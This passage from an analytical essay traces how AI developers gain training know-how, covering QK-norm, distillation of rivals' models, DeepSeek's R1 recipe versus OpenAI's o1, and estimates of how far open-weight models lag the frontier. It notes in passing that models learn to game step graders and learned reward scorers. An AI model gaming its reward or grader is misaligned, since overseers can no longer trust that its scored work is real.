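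Anyone who downloads the corrected code now avoids that fault without knowing it existed. A newcomer with a different fault would be worse off than Hugging Face was, because it would have no earlier model of its own to compare against. The guide recommends asking other teams for copies of their models saved partway through training, which is sensible but only works if those teams kept any.

Hugging Face had already published a longer technical manual on spreading training across many chips. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the manual draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, and took over six months of work and a year of computing time. Followers can read the results for free. But the later guide still calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline", and argues that a team that trains a model every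 quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also says that two or three people could now pretrain something like Meta's Llama 3. Its writers have trained many models, so they may underestimate how much such a team would need to know.

### From a painful lesson to a default setting

The cure for Marin's loss spikes shows how a lesson can end up in code. It is called QK-norm, and it concerns attention, the step in which a model decides how much each token should draw on the others. For every token, the model computes two lists of d numbers, a query (q) and a key (k). To compare two tokens, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d:

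score = q · k / √d

The model then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their shares are 73 and 27 per cent. But the queries and keys can grow without limit during training, and the scores grow with them. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995 per cent. A slight adjustment to the parameters may then shift nearly all of the share to a different token, so the loss can jump.

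QK-norm rescales every query and key so that its entries have a typical size of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13). A rescaled list of d entries has length √d, so the score can't exceed √d × √d / √d, which is √d. In Marin's model d was 128, which caps the score at about 11.3, apart from a scale that the model learns.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Ai2 had already reported that QK-norm better protects large models against spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists it among eight changes for making training more stable. Marin's developers knew about it but thought they could do without it, because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable.

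When the spikes came, the Marin team asked around. Some people told them the run was doomed, while others, including some they trusted, said privately that it was probably fine. They lowered the limit on the error signals from 1.0 to 0.2, but that didn't fix the problem. Luca Soldaini, then at Ai2, suggested skipping any unusually large update, as the OLMo software did. That software was public, but according to Marin, the team added the feature because of his tip. Collins's laser builders learned about the capacitor lead in much the same way. Microsoft has since recruited Soldaini.

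After 2.7 trillion tokens, the team gave up on these remedies and added QK-norm to the half-trained model. They did this by switching to the published design of Alibaba's Qwen3, which differs from their original design only in including QK-norm. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

Marin's later Delphi models use the Qwen3 design from the start, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. A newcomer who copies their settings gets QK-norm without having seen a loss spike or knowing what the setting is for. Marin can also now predict the final loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2 per cent, using a three-hundredth of that run's compute. That should help a developer notice early when a large run is going wrong.

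A default can't fully replace judgement. Marin's developers point out that Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, so a team that tunes its other settings well enough may not need it. A default also addresses only the problem it was written for. Late in the same run, the training loss shifted again and stayed there, this time because the software was shuffling the text badly and feeding the model batches of similar documents. Hugging Face had a related fault with SmolLM3, where the software read long documents straight through. Its engineers recognised the pattern quickly because they had tracked down something similar a few years earlier.

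Software now also does some of the skilled work that OPT's engineers had to do by hand. Marin's training run started on machines that Google could take back at any moment, yet "recovery was nearly automatic", according to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025).

The results suggest that a team can now build a fairly strong model using public knowledge. Averaged across 19 tests, Marin's finished model scored about two points above OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter version and about three points below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers released the weights but not the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's next model came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding.

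Companies can use this knowledge too. In early 2026 Arcee AI, a small American firm, released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee's leaders discuss building a team to train such models in six months. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers as examples of this kind of design. Arcee's experience comes fairly close to testing whether a company can succeed using public papers without veterans of a leading laboratory, though Arcee had already trained smaller models and had partners to help with data and computing.

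### Released weights

A follower that downloads an open-weight model can skip the training run. Hugging Face tells readers near the start of its long guide to training that they may not need to train a model. Even a developer that wants to change an existing model a great deal can save most of the cost, because training it on another trillion tokens is much cheaper than training a new one on ten trillion.

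A follower can learn only part of how a model was made from its released weights and the accompanying files. The files give the design, including the number and size of the layers. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on Meta's Llama design, and Moonshot AI started from DeepSeek-V3's for Kimi K2. But the files don't contain the training text, the failed experiments or the reasons for any setting. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* couldn't estimate the training compute of Mistral's models because the company hadn't disclosed how many tokens it used. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba gave only a maximum of 18 trillion tokens and declined to give exact numbers for each model size.

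Cottier estimated that the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on practical uses of language models by about half a month, with an interval of zero to two months. He expected hardly any effect on progress in training better models, because the leading developers already had models as good and everyone else still lacked the compute and the people to train new ones. Such releases may have a larger effect today, because the best open models are much closer to the leading ones than OPT-175B and BLOOM were. Even so, a company that only downloads models can never be ahead of whoever releases them, and it would have no new models if the releases stopped.

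### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they can also distill a rival's model if the rival sells access. The weaker model learns from examples how the stronger one handles the tasks in the sample, such as how it sets out a proof or recovers from an error in a program, so nobody has to put the skill into words. However, the engineers who distill a rival's model learn almost nothing about how the rival trained it.

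Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale, in breach of its terms and through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, mostly about reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models.

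Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Its weakest claim is that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. The announcement gives the number of exchanges but no test of how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek, perhaps the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, though it may also have used other companies' models.

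DeepSeek said in 2025 that the web pages it trained V3 on contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included those answers deliberately. Lambert has argued that "distillation attack" is an overblown name for what is mainly a policy question about who may use these services and what they may do with the output. Other critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on books without permission. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect how much distillation helps a follower.

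Distillation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary practice, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in its report on the accusations. Open projects use a lot of text from other models. About 30 per cent of the mixture that Marin used for most of its training was synthetic, meaning written or rewritten by models. The makers of those models had mostly allowed this, while Anthropic had forbidden it, but the technical effect may be much the same.

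The amounts are small compared with a full training run. If the average exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on over 450 times as many. So distillation on this scale can't replace the main part of training, and a follower still needs a good model of its own to start from. But a small amount of the right text can help a lot late in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a collection of just 10.7 billion tokens for strengthening OLMo 2's mathematics, less than 0.3 per cent of the size of the main corpus.

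An early experiment found strict limits to distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the results about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had picked up its confident style and were hardly any better at tasks the examples didn't cover. Later developers have had much stronger starting models and far more examples, and small models improved a great deal at mathematics after training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation therefore seems to transfer a skill fairly well where the examples are dense, but broad knowledge rather badly.

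### AI systems as engineers

An AI system that can write and debug training code is another way to get know-how without hiring anyone who has it. It is trained on papers, manuals and public code, and it can run experiments and check the results. An engineer who has never seen a number-format problem like OPT's could give the system the error logs and might well get the right explanation.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested part of this in *PaperBench*. They asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent research papers from scratch, without the original code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which had 8,316 separate items. The best agent scored 21 per cent. On a subset of three papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work. The human score suggests how much a skilled reader can recover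 from a paper alone in two days. The AI score is out of date because agents have improved greatly since then.

By July 2026, engineering was no longer the main difficulty, at least in the two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave questions from unpublished research to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the view that judgement about which experiments are worth running, and what the results show, is harder to acquire than the ability to run them.

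The laboratories' self-reported figures are higher. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. It used its own models to make the second estimate. OpenAI says that it has built an "automated research intern", though a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Engineers may hand over the routine parts first, so the share of code that AI writes may overstate its share of the skill.

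Followers can buy much of this help, since the companies sell access to their models. It should matter most to teams with few experienced engineers, and could help them raise hardware utilisation or avoid some failed training runs. But the leading developers use their newest models internally before anyone else can, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. An agent also cannot have been trained on the logs of another company's private training runs, so it will help most with problems that someone has already written up.

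AI systems seem to help less where the work is physical. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core series, and the difference was not significant. The novices with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also tested only models from mid-2025. The contrast with software fits Collins's idea of bodily skill, since a language model can write and run training code itself but can only tell a novice how to handle a cell culture.

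### Secrecy since 2023

In 2022 Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the top language model developers would become more closed each year. He had found that they still published most of their designs and settings. He thought this was partly because good researchers want credit for their work and prefer employers who let them publish, but he expected commercial pressure and worries about misuse to outweigh these incentives.

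He seems to have been right that AI developers would disclose less. OpenAI had stopped describing its methods by the time it released GPT-4, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual survey led by Stanford researchers, the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies in the survey.

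Secrecy limits some ways that know-how spreads much more than others. A company can stop publishing immediately and can restrict who uses its models, although Anthropic's complaints suggest that such restrictions work imperfectly. It can do little about what its former employees remember. Secrecy at leading developers also gives others a reason to publish. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all presented their copies of GPT-3 partly as a response to OpenAI's refusal to release the original, and Cottier expected such reactions to continue for at least five years.

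Public information is scarcest for the largest training runs. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Marin's took about the same. Grok 4 took nearly 400 times as much. Even DeepSeek-V3, which its developers described in unusual detail, used about a 150th of Grok 4's compute. A follower can now learn from public sources how to keep a few thousand chips working together, and software that does this automatically is increasingly available. For problems that arise only with 100,000 chips, it would have to hire someone who has dealt with them or work them out itself.

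## How quickly followers matched reasoning models, and how far behind they are now

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It published almost nothing about how it trained the model. A little over four months later DeepSeek, with a fraction of OpenAI's compute, released R1, which scored similarly on several of the same tests. Meta had taken 23 months to follow GPT-3 with OPT-175B, even though it had OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to work from. Of the recent cases, R1 is probably the hardest for a sceptic about the demonstration effect to explain.

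### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and beat people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the American maths Olympiad team, it placed among the country's top 500 students. It solved 74 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with about 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI also published a chart in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with the compute used to train it and with the time it spent on each answer.

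OpenAI described its method in little more than a sentence, saying it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to make good use of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI disclosed slightly more than a pure demonstration would have, because rivals learned which general approach had worked. The American government disclosed about as much in 1945 when it said it had made both bomb materials.

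OpenAI didn't disclose o1's size, its training problems or how they were scored. Customers paid for every token of o1's reasoning but saw only a summary, which the programmer Simon Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including that it wanted to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable, but it also mentioned "competitive advantage". Rivals could have trained their own models on the full reasoning if customers had been able to read it.

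### What outsiders guessed

Many outsiders expected a more elaborate method. In 2023 OpenAI had published research on process rewards, where a second model grades every step of a solution. It had also hired Noam Brown, who was known for poker programs that search ahead through possible moves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, mentions both as signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning. A popular theory was therefore that o1 searched a tree of partial solutions, as a chess program searches moves, and used a grader to choose between branches.

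DeepSeek tried process rewards and tree search and reported that neither worked well. Process rewards require grading each step, but it is hard to define a single step in a general argument and harder to judge whether it is right. A model also learns to game the grader. Tree search was difficult because there are far more ways to continue a text than legal moves in chess. DeepSeek added that other teams might still get these methods to work. OpenAI has never fully described o1's training, so outsiders can't rule out that it used either method, but R1 showed that a follower could do without them.

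Outsiders knew that o1 existed but not which of these paths to take, and some spent months on the wrong one. OpenAI's one-sentence description was more helpful, at least to readers who took it literally.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. It first used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the training software scored answers by fixed rules. It compared maths answers with known solutions, ran code to see if it worked, and checked that the model had put its reasoning in the right place. No person or second model judged the reasoning itself.

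DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each gets a reward, r. The software then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token of the correct answers slightly more likely and every token of the wrong ones slightly less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises too much drift from an earlier version of the model. Then it repeats this with new questions.

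R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as it increasingly checked its work and went back to try another approach. Nobody had shown it examples of this, but answers that included such checks were more often right, so training made them more common.

The method depends heavily on the starting model. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance. A developer who knew the formula but lacked a good base model could make almost no progress with it.

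R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the finished model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with fixed rules again, and added a reward for sticking to one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with examples of ordinary writing and other tasks, and used the result (about 800,000 examples in all) for more fine-tuning.
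4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness, where a learned model of people's preferences did some of the scoring.

DeepSeek left the learned scorer until last because a model can learn to exploit one. An engineer can read the whole recipe in an hour, so nearly all of it is explicit knowledge. But DeepSeek wrote it down only after succeeding.

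### R1 compared with o1

The table gives the scores DeepSeek published for R1 and for the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, it said, o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | What it covers | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | School competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
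| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1's lead on AIME means little, since the test has only 30 problems and 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. The clearest difference is on SimpleQA, which mostly tests factual recall. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code adds few facts, and R1's base model probably had much less training than o1's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, as a speculative guess, ten times that for o1.

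Whether R1 matched o1 depends on the tests. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but had not fully caught up. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own selection of tests, and R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. By their count, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's first release. Measuring from the release of the full o1 and relying on the table above instead gives 46 days.

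### What R1 cost

DeepSeek released cost figures for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. As with its earlier figure for V3, it priced chip time at two dollars an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

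The three R1 stages cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3. Some news reports gave this as the price of R1, but it leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

As with V3, the R1 figures cover only chip time for the stages listed, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. Cottier assumed that a start-up with experienced engineers would use four times as much compute in total as in its final runs. At that multiple, the chip time for DeepSeek's whole project would have cost about $23 million. Epoch AI points out that two similar Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

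DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the American export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the two firms had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate, and others think it is too high. The R1 paper lists nearly 200 contributors. Some of them had invented GRPO for an earlier mathematics model and published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released a preview of o1.

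R1 is weak evidence that a demonstration lets anyone catch up, because DeepSeek already had the chips, base model, engineers and algorithm. It seems mainly to have lacked the confidence to apply them on a large scale, or not to have made doing so a priority.

### Whether DeepSeek used o1's answers

If DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, distillation partly explains the short lag. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it didn't publish the evidence.

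Hiding o1's reasoning made distillation harder but did not prevent it. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that an open model they had fine-tuned on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's service beat the early version of o1 on AIME. They had previously been trying to work out OpenAI's method themselves, and they expressed concern that such shortcuts would discourage people from doing that work.

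DeepSeek denies having copied o1's reasoning and says that V3's training text ended in July 2024, before any advanced reasoning model was public, though that text did include some answers by earlier OpenAI models. R1-Zero is better evidence than the denial, because it was trained on its own attempts, graded by a rule, and other groups have since got the same kind of training to work. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be completely sure whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data but thought the method was good enough without it. Some of o1's answers could still have been included in the later fine-tuning, but they were probably not the main reason for R1's success.

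### Small rebuilds

Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had reproduced the core of R1-Zero for less than $30. In a project called TinyZero, the group trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, as R1-Zero had, but it was good only at number puzzles.

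A Stanford-led team built a model called s1 by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Together with a technique that made the model think for longer, this raised its AIME score from 27 to 57 per cent, above the early version of o1 but far below R1. Alibaba had trained the starting model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took. The seven chip-hours therefore came on top of a training run that probably cost millions of dollars.

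A later experiment raised doubts about how much some of these rebuilds had taught their models. Researchers trained one of Alibaba's mathematics models with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Apparently, Alibaba's model already had most of the skill, and almost any further training brought it out.

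ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides stronger evidence that missing know-how slows followers. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning took Qwen2.5-32B to 47 per cent on AIME. When ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to the same model, they reached only 30 per cent, and concluded that the R1 paper had left out important details. The gaps delayed this well-equipped team by two months at most. By March 2025 it had worked out four changes, including a fix for the model's tendency to settle too early on one way of answering, and reached 50 per cent. It published the changes along with its code.

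Small groups can do better by training a model on R1's answers than by imitating R1's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and the model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent on AIME and only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would score 25 per cent. None of the small groups trained a base model as good as DeepSeek's or reached R1's level across the full range of tests.

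### How far behind open-weight models are now

Most measurements of the current lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They usually estimate how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level is a different question, which requires a forecast.

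In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months since the start of the year. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open model has to score higher in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

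In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has few of them.

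The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results according to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

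It then rescales capability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 should therefore succeed about 39 per cent of the time.

Most of this gap comes from a few tests. In three mathematics competitions, the two models scored within four points of each other. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

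Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, so it shows how much estimates of the lag depend on the method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one figure for all subjects and another for cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Cloutier and colleagues use tests of coding, research and office work.

| Measurement | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
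|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agentic tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

Newer results are towards the upper end. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October 2026, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the leaders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at writing exploits,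 it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about half the time.

These figures probably understate the real lag. Developers can prepare for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that such tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies may run the models badly. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, so followers were further behind than release dates suggested.

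These estimates show no clear trend. AISI's cyber figures show the lag shrinking, but Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four. Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, but they have data for only three eras. In the latest, the lag is 4.8 months if the era's first leading model is Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months if it is GPT-5.2. Half of the previous era's 8.5 months is about 4.3, so the 6-month figure fits their claim poorly.

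### Three kinds of follower

An average for open-weight models is a poor guide to other followers. Companies with resources similar to OpenAI's have usually been quicker. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, three months after o1's first version, and Anthropic released one in February 2025. The leaders now overtake one another within weeks. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scores 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.4 from six weeks earlier.

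Resources don't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly. Meta had an enormous amount of compute and could read DeepSeek's paper, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was disappointing. A year later, after Meta spent heavily on hiring people from its rivals, its Muse Spark model came within about two months of the leaders. Meta's earlier trouble looks more like a problem of know-how or management than of chips.

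Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are four to eight months behind on most measures. They have large teams and train their own base models, but with much less compute. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch thinks distillation reduces such a gap by "several times" without closing it. It doubts that copying ideas helps poorer developers much more than richer ones, since richer developers also read the poorer ones' papers. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

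Universities and small groups don't really have a measurable lag, because hardly any try to match the leading models overall. They build on models that others have paid for, and may reach a good score in one subject within weeks. They have done better in narrower fields. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months, with little public information to work from. The model was far smaller than a leading language model, and the team had worked on proteins for many years.

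### Why a short lag doesn't prove a demonstration effect

Two developers can finish close together without either influencing the other. If two companies are working on the same problem, unaware of each other, and each is equally likely to succeed at any time in the same twelve months, they will finish four months apart on average. With five such companies, the average gap between the first and second to finish is two months. The scenario is invented, but it shows that the four months between o1 and R1 would not be surprising even if DeepSeek had never heard of o1.

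Many people were working on the problem. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. In November 2024, before R1, Ai2 published its own version of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek also put a preview of its reasoning model online 69 days after o1's preview, which is very little time to build one from scratch.

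On the other hand, all these companies had the ingredients for months without producing anything like o1, and then four or five of them did within about half a year of seeing it. The best direct testimony comes from Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot AI, which announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1. By his account, the company had found more than a year earlier that long chains of reasoning worked in small models, but had given them low priority, mainly because they were expensive to run. It changed its mind after o1, so the demonstration effect worked even on a company that already had the idea.

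Measuring the demonstration's effect requires an estimate of when each follower would have succeeded without it. Cottier made such an estimate for GPT-3, but nobody seems to have made one for o1. Dated internal records would help most. If DeepSeek moved people and chips to reasoning in the weeks after 12 September 2024, the demonstration mattered, though less so if the project was already growing quickly in August. Even these records might be hard to interpret, because Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project in July, so rivals may have learned something before the official date.

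Delays between finishing a model and releasing it could also help test whether rivals depend on the demonstration. If they do, their efforts should pick up soon after the announcement. If they mostly catch up through parallel work and shared methods, their progress shouldn't depend on whether the leader announces a result immediately or seven months later. One case can't distinguish between these explanations, but twenty might, as long as they include followers that tried and failed, which are normally left out when lags are calculated.

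To test how much distillation helps followers, a developer could train one copy of a model with a rival's answers and one without, but no company has much reason to publish the result. Outsiders could instead look at how quickly rivals match capabilities that a company has shown but not sold, since rivals can't train on answers they can't get. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which showed one of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen, but let only selected organisations use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump that month and went on general sale, which weakens the comparison somewhat because rivals could train on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that the American president's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3, so even whether a follower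 had access to a restricted model may be disputed.
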